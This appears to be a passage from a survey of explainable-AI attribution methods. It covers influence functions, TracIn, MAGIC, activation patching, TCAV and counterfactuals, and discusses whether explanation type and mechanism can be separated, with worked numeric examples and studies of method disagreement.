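The approximation's accuracy is easy to check for a model that predicts the same number for everyone, with half the squared error as the loss. Training on the outcomes 2, 4 and 9 gives their average, 5. Without the 9, the average is 3, so the real change is −2. For the estimate, H is 1 and the slope of the loss on the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. The prediction therefore rises by 4 per unit of extra weight on the 9. Removing the 9 takes away a weight of 1/3, so the estimated change is −4/3. This is two-thirds of the real change because the approximation is meant for small changes in weight, and the 9 is a third of the data. With 100 records, the estimate would be 99% of the real change.

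In this formula, a positive influence means that the training example increases the test loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign, so a positive score there means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

For a network with millions of parameters, H is too large to invert. Koh and Liang avoid inverting it by using products of H with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Their derivation also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Logistic regression meets this assumption, but neural networks generally don't. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining.

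### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which measures the influence of training records without removing any of them. Each time training uses a record, the parameters change, and so does the loss on the test example. The ideal version of TracIn credits the record with the resulting reduction in loss. Added up over all records, the credits equal the total reduction over training, which is completeness with the untrained model as the baseline. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls TracIn the integrated gradients of training examples, and Mukund Sundararajan is an author of both methods.

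The order of the training data can determine whether a record appears helpful or harmful. Suppose the one-number model starts at 0, the test outcome is 6, and each training step moves the prediction halfway to the current record. The loss starts at 18. Training on a 4 moves the prediction to 2 and the loss to 8, so the 4 gets a credit of 10. Training on a 9 then moves the prediction to 5.5 and the loss to 0.125, so the 9 gets 7.875. If training uses the 9 first, the 9 gets about 16.9 and the 4 gets −0.4, because by then the 4 moves the prediction away from 6.

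In practice, TracIn replaces each reduction with a product of gradients:

TracIn(z, t) = Σ η × ∇L(t) · ∇L(z),

where the sum covers the steps that used z, and η is the step size. A step on z moves the parameters by −η ∇L(z), so multiplying by the slope of the test loss gives the approximate change. On a small digit classifier, the approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss per step. The usual version evaluates the gradients only at a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this may reduce accuracy, but Garima and colleagues see one advantage, since the checkpoint version ignores the accidental order of the records.

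They tested TracIn by giving wrong labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Ranking images by their influence on their own loss put more than 80% of the mislabelled ones in the top fifth, compared with less than half for influence functions. This is useful for cleaning data, but it doesn't show that TracIn predicts the effect of retraining, which it isn't meant to do. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, TracIn treats the training set as fixed, whereas earlier methods define influence by changes to the set. The difference shows up with duplicates, because TracIn credits both copies whenever training uses them.

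### Datamodels and a test against retraining

Datamodels are the counterpart of LIME for training examples. The analyst trains many models on random subsets of the training data and records each model's output for one test example. A linear model is then fitted to predict that output from ones and zeros marking which records were in the subset, and its coefficients are the scores. Each record has its own coefficient, so a dataset of 50,000 records requires a very large number of trained models. TRAK estimates the same coefficients from the gradients of a few models. Zhang, Han and colleagues list TRAK under linear approximation, but by mechanism it is at least as much a gradient-based method.

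In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compared such estimates with actual retraining. They removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, retrained a classifier, recorded its loss on test images, and repeated this for many random subsets. Each attribution method predicted the losses by adding up the scores of the removed images. Predictions from the earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC (a version of influence functions for large networks), had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the real losses, compared with 0.96 for the new method, MAGIC. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance.

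MAGIC is also gradient-based. It works backward through every training step to compute the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to the weight of each training example. Koh and Liang's formula gives the same derivative for a model at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. The earlier methods' poor results therefore seem to come from their approximations, not from using gradients to estimate the effect of removing an example. However, the comparison somewhat disadvantages the earlier methods, because they are designed to predict the average over many training runs, while Ilyas and Engstrom fixed all the randomness in training and tested predictions for one particular model.

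Even the exact derivative describes only small changes, so MAGIC's predictions get worse when 20% of the data is missing. MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to changes in the weights, and each prediction explained takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation for large sets of predictions. One backward pass through training can handle any weighted mixture of test losses, so they run passes for a few well-chosen mixtures and approximately reconstruct the individual scores from the results.

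### Patching components

Suppose a prompt mentions Mary and John and then describes John handing something to someone, so that the next word should be "Mary". To find out which attention heads matter, researchers use activation patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record M, its raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".
2. Run it on a contrasting prompt with the names swapped, and save the activation (the output values) of one head.
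3. Run the first prompt again with the saved activation in place of the head's own, and record the change in M.

If a is the head's activation on the first prompt and a + δ is its activation on the second, the effect is

M(a + δ) − M(a).

This is occlusion applied to a component, with the contrasting prompt as the baseline. Every component needs its own run, and a single layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass as

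∇M · δ,

the slope of M with respect to the activation, multiplied by the change. This is gradient times input with a baseline other than zero, and saturation affects it in the same way. If x1 in the small function were an activation that fell from 1 to 0 while x2 stayed at 0.5, patching would measure a change of −0.5 but attribution patching would predict 0.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching on fourteen combinations of models and tasks, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of true effects. In GPT-2, one head ranked seventh by activation patching but twenty-seventh by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The errors come mostly from the layers after the component, so the component's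 own nonlinearity doesn't help predict them.

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a public competition, gives a less clear result. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report how well methods find a circuit, a small part of the network that can do a task without the rest. The methods score the connections between components. The test keeps the connections with the highest scores, replaces everything else with activations from the contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. Exact patching has results for only three combinations (higher is better):

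| Model and task | Exact patching | Attribution patching | Attribution patching with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 2.30 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| Qwen-2.5, names | 1.21 | 0.26 | 1.63 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.16 |

Exact patching did much better than plain attribution patching on the names task and equally well on multiple choice. But attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages slopes between the two prompts, beat exact patching in two cases out of three. This is probably because exact patching measures one connection at a time, while the test keeps many connections at once. Like occlusion, exact patching misses parts that can substitute for each other. Activation patching is therefore the right standard for measuring the effect of a single component, but not necessarily for choosing a group.

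Researchers can also combine exact and estimated effects. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured the effects of 256 neurons per layer exactly. Some were a representative sample, and the rest were the neurons with the largest estimates. Estimation errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign, so the researchers shifted all the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. Corrections learned from other prompts were less reliable. They cut the error of average effects by at least 75% on factual questions but raised it by 52% for one model on the names task.

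COAR, in the last row of the table, disables random sets of components and fits a linear model to the results, much as datamodels do with training records.

### Concepts

The same techniques also extend to explanation types that Zhang, Han and colleagues leave out of their table. To score stripes for the category "zebra", for example, TCAV takes four steps:

1. Run the network on images of striped things and on random images, and record the activations of one layer.
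2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction v in which its score for "striped" rises fastest represents the concept.
3. For each zebra photograph, compute the directional derivative ∇f · v, the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move in direction v.
4. Report the proportion of zebra photographs for which this derivative is positive.

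For example, in a layer with two activations, a gradient of (2, −1) and a v of (0.6, 0.8) give a derivative of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. This is positive, so this photograph counts towards the score. A derivative of 40 would count the same, because TCAV uses only the sign.

TCAV and attribution patching use almost the same calculation, multiplying the gradient at an internal layer by a direction. In attribution patching, the direction is the difference in activations between two prompts, and the result concerns a component of the model. TCAV gives a result about a concept because its direction comes from a set of examples that a person chose.

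Perturbation works for concepts too. In a second track of the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe, the goal was to find the part of an activation that represents a concept, such as the country a city is in. The test replaces that part with its value from a prompt about another city and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. For Llama-3.1, a standard method succeeded in 64% of cases at the best layer. Arad and colleagues caution that more flexible methods can find concepts that aren't in the model.

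### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual search looks for an altered input c that is close to x and gets the desired output. One common way is to minimize

λ × (f(c) − target)² + distance(x, c),

where λ sets how much reaching the target matters relative to staying close. If the network has useful slopes, gradient descent can do this by starting at x and repeatedly moving c a little in the direction that lowers the total. The alternative is to try many altered inputs, keep the promising ones and vary them further, which requires only the model's outputs.

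Both procedures look for the same thing, but they don't always find it. Suppose we want the small function to fall from 1 to 0.5, starting at (1, 1). The nearest input that does this is (0.25, 0.25). Gradient descent never leaves (1, 1) because all the slopes there are 0, but a search that tries distant inputs can find the answer. Search is also easier to use with features that take only whole numbers, such as Alex's number of loans, although it may need many more runs of the model.

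A linear approximation can also suggest a counterfactual. If each extra percentage point of on-time payments adds 0.4 points, Alex would need 19/0.4 = 47.5 more percentage points to get from 31 to 50 points. That would take the payment rate from 60% to 107.5%, which is impossible. An analyst would have to rule out such values and check any suggestion on the real model.

With these two types, the grid gains the following columns:

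| Technique | Concepts | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | swap the concept's value inside the network | search over altered inputs |
| Gradient | TCAV | gradient descent on the input |
| Linear approximation | fit the output to the presence of each concept | solve a surrogate model for the target |

### The empty cells

Zhang, Han and colleagues treat the gaps in their table as suggestions for research. One suggestion was to use second derivatives for components, which Zhang and Wang did a year later by adding ½ δᵀHδ to the attribution patching estimate. Here H contains the second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. On the names task with Llama-3.1-8B, this correction reduced the error from 20% to 8%, and repeating it in five smaller steps reduced the error to under 4%. In the smaller Pythia-410M, the change in activation was so large that a single correction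 raised the error from 22% to 47%.

But the second derivatives in that row serve different purposes. For components, they correct for the curvature of the output. In influence functions, the inverse of H accounts for how strongly the training data constrains the parameters, and integrated Hessians measures how pairs of features interact. A reader could have correctly predicted from the table that second derivatives would be useful for components, but could not have copied the method from the neighbouring cells.

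There is a gap for learned masks over training data because each adjustment to such a mask needs a new training run, while adjusting a mask over pixels needs only one run of the network. MAGIC's derivatives would make it possible to search for such a mask, though the search would still take a lot of computation. A method by Yoon and colleagues (2020), which Zhang, Han and colleagues list among those outside their categories, may already fill the gap. It uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to value data, training a second network to choose which records to use. This amounts to learning a mask, although the choice is evaluated by the model's general performance and not by one output.

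Analysts could also apply other game-theoretic values to components. For example, a linear fit that weights all sets equally gives the Banzhaf value, so COAR's coefficients would estimate the components' Banzhaf values if COAR disabled each component with a probability of one half.

Other combinations are impossible in principle, but these gaps show up only if the table has a row for propagation rules or records what access a method needs:

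- A method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs can't score its components, because two networks can compute the same function with different parts.
- A method that sees only the finished model can't score its training examples. The one-number model predicts 5 after training on 2, 4 and 9, but also after training on three 5s.
- Gradient descent can't find counterfactuals for a decision tree, whose slopes are 0 wherever they exist.
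- A propagation rule can't produce a counterfactual by itself, because it divides up the existing output. If Alex had no savings, the epsilon rule would give savings a share of 0, even if saving a little were the easiest way to raise the score.

Propagation rules work for model components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang describe relevance patching, a 2025 method that replaces the gradients in attribution patching with propagation coefficients. It is less clear why propagation methods would be missing for training examples. Training is also a long calculation, so someone could define rules for passing relevance back through it, but they would first have to decide what the rules should conserve at each step.

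### Features of training examples

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, score the pixels of training images. Their method first measures how similarly a training image and a test image affect the network:

S = cosine of the angle between ∇L(training image) and ∇L(test image).

These gradients are with respect to the network's parameters. A high S means that a training step on the training image would also reduce the loss on the test image. The method then takes the gradient of S with respect to the training image's pixels and averages it over noisy copies of that image, as SmoothGrad does. Computing S is data attribution. Taking its gradient with respect to the pixels is feature attribution, but it explains S instead of the network's output. The heatmap therefore depends on both images. When a training photograph contained a person and a dog, the person's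 pixels scored highest for a test image of a person, and the dog's pixels for a test image of a dog.

Koh and Liang used the idea before it had a name, when they differentiated their influence formula with respect to the features of a training example. Bacha and George write that nobody recognized its use for explanation at the time. But Koh and Liang do say that this derivative can identify the features most responsible for a prediction, although they mainly used it to design attacks on training data.

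To test the heatmaps, Bacha and George kept only some of the pixels of a training image, replaced the rest with the dataset average, and took one more training step on the result. The loss on the test image fell by 0.08 on average when they kept the 20% of pixels with the highest scores, but rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20%. The advantage was no longer statistically clear once they kept 70%. By definition, S measures something close to the effect of a single step, so this test checks the calculation more than it provides evidence about full retraining.

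Their most convincing example is a network that learned a shortcut. They added a red square to every training image of a sheep but to no images of cows, and the network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which doesn't explain the error. The heatmap of the most influential training image highlighted the red square. No heatmap of the test image could have shown the square, because it wasn't in that image.

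## Whether explanation type and mechanism can be separated

The plain gradient scores Alex's six facts and influence functions score past applicants, although both rely on a backward pass. Occlusion also scores Alex's facts, but without derivatives. Cases like these suggest that explanation type and mechanism are separate. This could mean any of three things, from modest to ambitious:

- Distinctness: type and mechanism are different descriptions, so giving one is not the same as giving the other.
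- Independence: either can vary while the other stays the same.
- Sufficiency: people who know an explanation's type can interpret it without knowing its mechanism.

The easiest claim to defend is that type and mechanism are distinct concepts. The type describes what a person receives, and the mechanism describes what the computer did to produce it. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" mean different things even if the same animals have both. Likewise, "gradient-based" and "feature scores" would mean different things even if every gradient-based method returned feature scores. This distinction is enough to justify Speith's separate dimensions for functioning and result. *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023), which builds a taxonomy from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, also defines some classes, such as intrinsic and post hoc methods, without mentioning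 what an explanation contains.

Independence has good support in the grid of techniques and objects. LIME and Anchors, which Sarpong and Commey compare, are a further example. Both methods alter the input at random and run the model on the results. LIME then fits a linear model and reports its coefficients, while Anchors looks for a rule that satisfies

P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies the rule) ≥ 1 − δ,

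where z is an altered input, f gives the model's decision, and δ is the failure rate that the user tolerates. With δ = 0.05, the rule "on-time rate below 70% and more than four loans" would qualify if at least 95% of the altered applications that satisfy it get the same decision as Alex.

But LIME and Anchors share a mechanism only in a broad sense, because fitting a line and searching for rules are different computations. A complete description of a program always determines the type of explanation it returns, so explanation type is independent of mechanism only when "mechanism" means a broad kind of computation, such as altering inputs or taking derivatives. Even an exact description of an explanation, such as a set of six scores, doesn't determine the mechanism, because a different program could have produced the same scores.

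### Combinations that do not occur

Type and mechanism are not completely independent, because some combinations are impossible. For example, a method that uses only a model's outputs can't score neurons, and a propagation rule can't produce a counterfactual by itself. Søgaard observes that local backward methods always produce feature attributions, which would be a much broader restriction because people could then infer the type from the mechanism.

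Influence functions cast doubt on this observation because they usually rely on gradients and can explain a single decision, but they assign scores to training examples. Søgaard avoids this counterexample only by classifying influence functions as forward methods. He could also argue that they aren't local in his sense, because the Hessian they use depends on the whole training set.

That reply works less well for GradDot, another method in the grid. GradDot computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the trained model's parameters for a training example and for a test example, then takes the dot product of the two gradients. Suppose a model has two parameters and the test example's gradient is (3, −1). A training example with a gradient of (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, so a small training step on it would reduce the test loss. A training example with a gradient of (−1, 2) scores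 −5, so a step on it would increase the loss. GradDot is local and backward under Søgaard's definitions because it needs only backward passes and fits nothing, but it scores training examples rather than features.

Søgaard could widen "attribution" to include any list of scores. The observation would then hold, but readers could no longer tell from the word whether the scores concern features, training examples or neurons. The remaining restrictions on combining explanation type and mechanism are narrower, and most come from what a method has access to. They make the two less independent, but type and mechanism are still distinct properties. A taxonomy can mark the impossible combinations and give the reason for each.

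### Surrogates and counterfactuals

Some terms seem to name both an explanation type and a mechanism. For example, a person can receive a surrogate model as an explanation, but the word "surrogate" also implies the procedure of fitting that model to the network's outputs.

Zhong deals with this by recording where a rule came from. If a bank makes its decisions with a list of rules, an analyst can read off the rule that applied to Alex. If the bank uses a network, the analyst can fit a decision tree to the network's outputs and report a rule from the tree. Either way, Alex might be told "refused because the on-time rate is below 80%". The explanation type is a rule in both cases, and "surrogate" describes only how the analyst obtained it. Even with the whole tree, Alex could not tell whether it was a surrogate, because an identical tree could have been the model that made the decision.

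"Counterfactual" is similarly used for both a mechanism and a type of explanation. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, write that LIME "synthesizes counterfactuals" when it cuts segments out of the input. In this sense, nearly every perturbation-based method uses counterfactuals. LIME may run the model on thousands of them, but its users see only the coefficients. A counterfactual explanation gives the user the altered input itself, which several mechanisms can find. Gradient descent works for many networks. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, Zhong describes EECE, a method that uses the leaves of the trees to find regions worth searching.

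One computation can also produce more than one type of explanation. FIDO-CA searches for a mask over the pixels of a photograph while a generative model fills in the parts that the mask removes. Sarpong and Commey treat it as a way to generate counterfactuals and say that it returns no feature scores. But the mask contains one number per pixel, which is all that Taimeskhanov and Garreau require of a feature attribution. The type of explanation therefore depends on whether a person receives the filled-in photograph or the mask, and a taxonomy of methods has to allow several types per method.

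### Feature scores that answer different questions

Suppose Alex's on-time payment rate has a score of 0.4 in one letter, where the score is a sensitivity, and −12 in another, where it is a share of the gap to the average applicant. Both are feature scores, so one could split feature scores into two types, sensitivities and shares.

An example from Sarpong and Commey shows why that isn't enough. They apply integrated gradients to x1 × x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the scores are (0.5, 0.5). With the baseline (1, 0), they are (0, 1), because only x2 differs from the baseline. Both results are shares from the same model, input and mechanism, yet x1 gets half the credit in the first and none in the second. Capturing this difference through types would require a separate type for every baseline. It is simpler to keep feature scores as one type and record the target quantity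 separately.

Sufficiency is false because Alex can't interpret the −12 without knowing what it measures. But Alex can sometimes know this without knowing the mechanism. If Alex knows that a score is the model's average slope over a certain range of similar applications, it makes no difference, apart from sampling error, whether the bank computed it with SmoothGrad or C-LIME. Alex does need to know the mechanism when a method, such as guided backpropagation, has no agreed target quantity apart from its procedure.

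The origin of an explanation can matter too. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes introspective explanations, which come from the process that made the decision, from post hoc rationalisations, which another process constructs. If the rule about the 80% on-time rate comes from the bank's own rule list, Alex can be sure that it will no longer apply once the rate reaches 80%, but if it comes from a surrogate tree, the network may treat the new application differently. Sheh and Monteath warn that users may be unable to tell the two kinds apart.

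They consider the distinction vital for correcting faults, predicting the behaviour of critical systems and checking legal compliance. However, they think that when a service robot has surprised someone, a plausible explanation may be better than the true one if the user is more likely to understand or accept it. This seems reasonable only when little depends on the explanation, because a plausible but wrong one could mislead the user about what the robot will do next.

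### Recording the mathematical choices

If interpretation depends mainly on the target quantity, a taxonomy could classify methods by that instead. The five choices that Sarpong and Commey list come close to this. To show how an analyst would report them, they specify one use of integrated gradients on a photograph:

| Choice | What it settles | Specification in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | what it means for a feature to be absent | the feature takes its value from a single baseline |
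| Baseline | what the input is compared with | a heavily blurred copy of the photograph |
| Path | the route from baseline to input | a straight line, in 200 steps |
| Perturbation distribution | which altered inputs count as nearby | not needed |
| Conservation rule | what quantity the backward pass distributes | not needed |

The five choices are part of a ten-item checklist. The example also specifies the network (ResNet-50), the output (the predicted category's score before conversion to a probability), the features (individual pixels) and the numerical error (below 1% compared with a run of 2,000 steps).

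Such a report makes disagreements between methods easier to interpret. According to Sarpong and Commey, a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise, it reflects differences in those choices. This principle leaves out their fifth choice, the conservation rule, which can also cause disagreements, such as the one between LRP's two ways of treating the bias.

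The conservation rule also differs from the other four choices because it describes how a method passes scores backward, while they define what the method is meant to compute. The list therefore combines target quantity and mechanism. It also barely describes the plain gradient, which needs none of the five choices unless one counts a neighbourhood that shrinks to a single point. The list's main drawback is its narrow scope. Sarpong and Commey treat Anchors as a borderline case because it produces a rule, which has no scores to add up, and several of their axioms don't apply to it.

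Taimeskhanov and Garreau reduce the specification to a single choice. They start with the simplest kind of model, which returns 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside it, and let the analyst decide how each feature scores for every such box. Since sums of boxes can approximate any continuous model, these decisions also determine the scores for all continuous models. This requires the attribution to be linear, and tiny changes in a model's outputs must cause only tiny changes in its scores. The score of feature i is then

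ai = ∫ f(y) dμi(y),

a weighted total of the model's outputs over all inputs y. The analyst chooses the weights μi, which can be negative and can depend on the input being explained.

One simple choice is to hold a feature at its actual value and average the output over all values of the others. For the small function at (1, 0.5), with inputs between 0 and 1, this gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0.875. A third feature that doesn't affect the output would score about 0.83, the average output. Many researchers would want such a feature to score 0, but Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop this requirement, along with completeness, because they consider both too restrictive.

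The existing methods they recover are all averages of this kind. Occlusion also fits their formula, with a weight of 1 on the real input and −1 on the input without the feature. The plain gradient does not fit, because a tiny ripple in the model can change its slopes greatly while barely changing its outputs. Integrated gradients does not fit for the same reason when there are two or more features. SmoothGrad fits if the model accepts the noisy inputs, because Stein's lemma turns its average slope into a weighted sum of outputs.

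The formula therefore groups SmoothGrad with occlusion and excludes integrated gradients, one of the best-known attribution methods. Classifying by type or mechanism would not give this result. The mathematical distinction is useful despite that omission, but the weights are hard to interpret for an image with thousands of pixels.

### Hybrid methods and the order of operations

Hybrid methods chain several operations together, so one type and one mechanism are too few to describe them. Zhong breaks down a method that explains why a system recommended one item instead of another, using Shapley values to guide a counterfactual search:

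1. List the features of the user and the item that could change.
2. Compute Shapley values for the current recommendation.
3. Search for changes that would lead to the other item, giving priority to the features with the most influence.
4. Run the model on each candidate and record the result.
5. Combine the scores and the counterfactual in one message.

The order matters because the Shapley values can change which counterfactual the search finds. Suppose we want to lower the small function's output from 1 to 0.5, starting at (1, 0.5), where the Shapley values are (0.75, 0.25). The nearest suitable input is (0.5, 0), at a distance of about 0.71. A search that changes only the feature with the highest score ends at (0, 0.5), which is a valid counterfactual but is farther away, at a distance of 1. Other methods work in the opposite order, combining many counterfactuals into feature scores for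 the whole model, but they would get the same two labels, "attribution" and "counterfactual".

One can still separate type and mechanism here by assigning them to each step instead of the whole method. Zhong's framework, GFGE, makes this possible by keeping the steps in order. Its record for each claim can also reveal missing evidence. If the bank tells Alex to reduce the number of loans, the record might show how the search found this change but contain no evidence that Alex can afford it. The analyst would then have to mark the claim as unresolved.

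GFGE's five roles are coarse, though. A single role, "post-hoc interpretation", covers the score computations of SHAP, integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM as well as the counterfactual search in step 3, so only the description of the operation distinguishes taking derivatives from removing features. A complete record also doesn't make an explanation correct, as Zhong acknowledges. GFGE is therefore better suited to auditing a particular explanation than to finding a method in a catalogue.

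### Assumptions about what an explanation is

Mattioli and colleagues classify methods by their philosophical assumptions: whether explanations exist independently of people, and how anyone can come to know them. They compare four methods that they regard as gradient-based and that all produce heatmaps:

| Method | Assumption about explanations | Main justification | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | they exist in the model | the chain rule gives them directly | logical positivist |
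| Grad-CAM | they exist, but people study them from a particular standpoint | the heatmap locates objects | contemporary realist |
| LRP | they are what people define them to be, here scores that add up to the output | the heatmap looks right | interpretive |
| Integrated gradients | they exist only relative to a baseline | arguments from axioms | postmodern |

The comparison helps explain why researchers can agree on how a method works and what it returns, yet disagree about whether it is good. Someone who judges a heatmap by how well it locates objects has little reason to care whether it satisfies an axiom. The same division appears among methods that score training examples. Mattioli and colleagues call influence functions positivist because they are meant to estimate the true influence of each example, and TracIn postmodern because it measures influence relative to the arbitrary parameters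 that training started from.

However, these labels describe how the original papers justified the methods more than what the methods compute. Mattioli and colleagues label SmoothGrad positivist and LIME realist, although C-LIME, a variant of LIME, produces the same scores as SmoothGrad in expectation. They acknowledge that later work may justify a method differently and that standards of justification depend on context. Their classification also takes more effort than one based on technique, and they concede that the extra effort may be unnecessary in everyday development.

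They advise researchers to choose methods whose assumptions match those of their field. They warn that using DeepLIFT in science would lead to contradictions, because it explains only differences from a reference. This seems too strict, since drug trials are scientific even though they measure a difference from a placebo.

### Sorting explanations by what people can change

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, starts from the purpose of an explanation. On the account of causation that Yao adopts, X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or its probability. An explanation should therefore show people where they could intervene to get the change they want. Yao distinguishes four kinds:

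- Diagnostic explanations identify what led the model to a particular output.
- Expectation explanations describe how the model behaves in general, which developers can influence through its architecture or training data.
- Explication explanations make an output understandable to a person, for instance through a better interface.
- Role explanations justify using the model for a particular job, for instance by showing that a person reviews its decisions.

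This classification pairs each kind of explanation with a test of whether it works. A diagnostic explanation of why the bank refused Alex could be accurate but incomprehensible to Alex. The bank would then need to present it more clearly, and switching to another attribution method might not help. Yao compares diagnostic methods to an aircraft's flight recorder, which helps investigators establish what happened on board, though a full investigation also covers the pilots, the maintenance crews and the regulations.

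Yao describes the taxonomy as incomplete, and it's too coarse for choosing among attribution methods. Saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values all fall under its diagnostic heading, while some entries under the other headings, such as regulations, aren't explanation methods. But Yao's criterion could also separate the attribution methods. The plain gradient shows how a small increase in Alex's on-time payment rate would change the score, and occlusion shows how replacing the rate with the baseline value would change it. Shapley values are harder to place, because they average the effects of many replacements and don't correspond to any single change that Alex or the bank could make.

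## Whether a method's class predicts how it behaves

A method's label tells users roughly what access to the network and how much computing time they need. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and assigns each class a characteristic fault. It calls an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict, within a set tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input in particular ways, such as masking a word.
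- Validity: the model saw inputs of that altered kind during training.

According to the paper, gradient methods violate agreement because a slope describes much smaller changes than people make, and perturbation methods violate validity because their baselines are unlike the training data.

This fits the plain gradient and a grey occluding square well. But integrated gradients evaluates the network on darkened photographs, so it can violate validity too. Its scores also cover the whole change from the baseline. C-LIME uses only outputs, yet with very little noise it measures a local slope and has the fault the paper assigns to gradients. Masking words satisfies validity if the model was trained on masked text. The faults come from the altered inputs a method uses, and its class label gives little information about those inputs.

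### Agreement within and between classes

If mechanism determined behaviour, methods with the same mechanism would mostly agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, provide the best-known evidence on this. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them conflict. Nearly all thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, so the researchers compared rankings and signs instead:

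| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features that appear in both explanations |
| Rank agreement | share of the top k that also have the same rank |
| Sign agreement | share of the top k that also have the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | share of the top k with the same rank and sign |
| Rank correlation | the two orderings of a chosen set of features, from −1 to 1 |
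| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order |

The researchers tested two perturbation-based methods (LIME and KernelSHAP) and four gradient-based ones (the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). They used data from COMPAS (seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants) and German Credit (twenty facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants), as well as news articles and photographs.

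On COMPAS, the gradient-based methods split into two pairs. The two sensitivity methods, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, agreed strongly with each other, as did the two methods that apportion the output, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs did not agree.

The same split appeared with logistic regression, which applies an S-shaped function to a weighted sum of the features. The methods therefore rank features as they would for a linear model. Sensitivity methods rank them by weight, and apportioning methods with an all-zero baseline rank them by weight times value. If two features have weights of 3 and 1 and values of 0.2 and 1, the sensitivity methods rank the first feature higher (3 against 1), while the apportioning methods rank the second higher (1 against 0.6). Model complexity can't explain this split, although Krishna and colleagues may be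 right in general when they suggest that disagreement may grow with complexity because complex models are harder to approximate.

Mechanism predicted behavior better on the news articles. The gradient-based methods had high rank correlations with one another. Integrated gradients had the lowest, but it still correlated much more with the other gradient-based methods than with LIME or KernelSHAP. This may be because the gradient-based methods use slopes with respect to the 300 numbers that represent each word in the network, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP remove whole words.

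On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. However, LIME and KernelSHAP scored large segments of each photograph, while the gradient-based methods scored individual pixels. A few segments are much easier to rank consistently than tens of thousands of pixels, so the gap does not by itself show that perturbation methods are more consistent.

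Some of the other figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance. For COMPAS, the researchers compared the top five of seven features. Two random rankings would share 5/7 of these (about 71%) on average, so high feature agreement there means little. For the news articles, they compared the top 11 of about 44 words. Random rankings would share 25% of these on average, so the 61% overlap between the plain gradient and gradient times input is a real similarity. Rank agreement on the articles was low, mostly below 0.1, but random rankings would average only about 0.02.

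Krishna and colleagues also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. Common reasons were that a method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it, that its scores matched intuition, and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. One participant gave a better reason, that the choice depends on whether one wants to compare with a baseline person or describe the model's local behaviour.

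### Disagreement inside one class

In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) kept the mechanism fixed and varied its settings. They studied a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. To explain its output, they altered one patch of an image at a time and measured the change in the network's probabilities. They varied the size and shape of the patches and what replaced them, such as the lowest value in the image, the average value of the background, a patch from elsewhere, or the same pixels in shuffled order. These choices alone produced ambiguous and sometimes contradictory heatmaps.

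The fill value matters because radar values have a physical meaning. Calm water reflects most of the signal away from the satellite and looks dark, so a patch filled with the lowest value may look like more water to the network, while one filled with the background average looks like dry land. The two heatmaps therefore measure the effects of different changes to the same patch.

Schlegel and Hänsch also describe work by Pihlgren and Främling (2025), who varied each step of a method like RISE. How they divided the image and sampled the masks could affect the explanations more than how they turned the outputs into scores.

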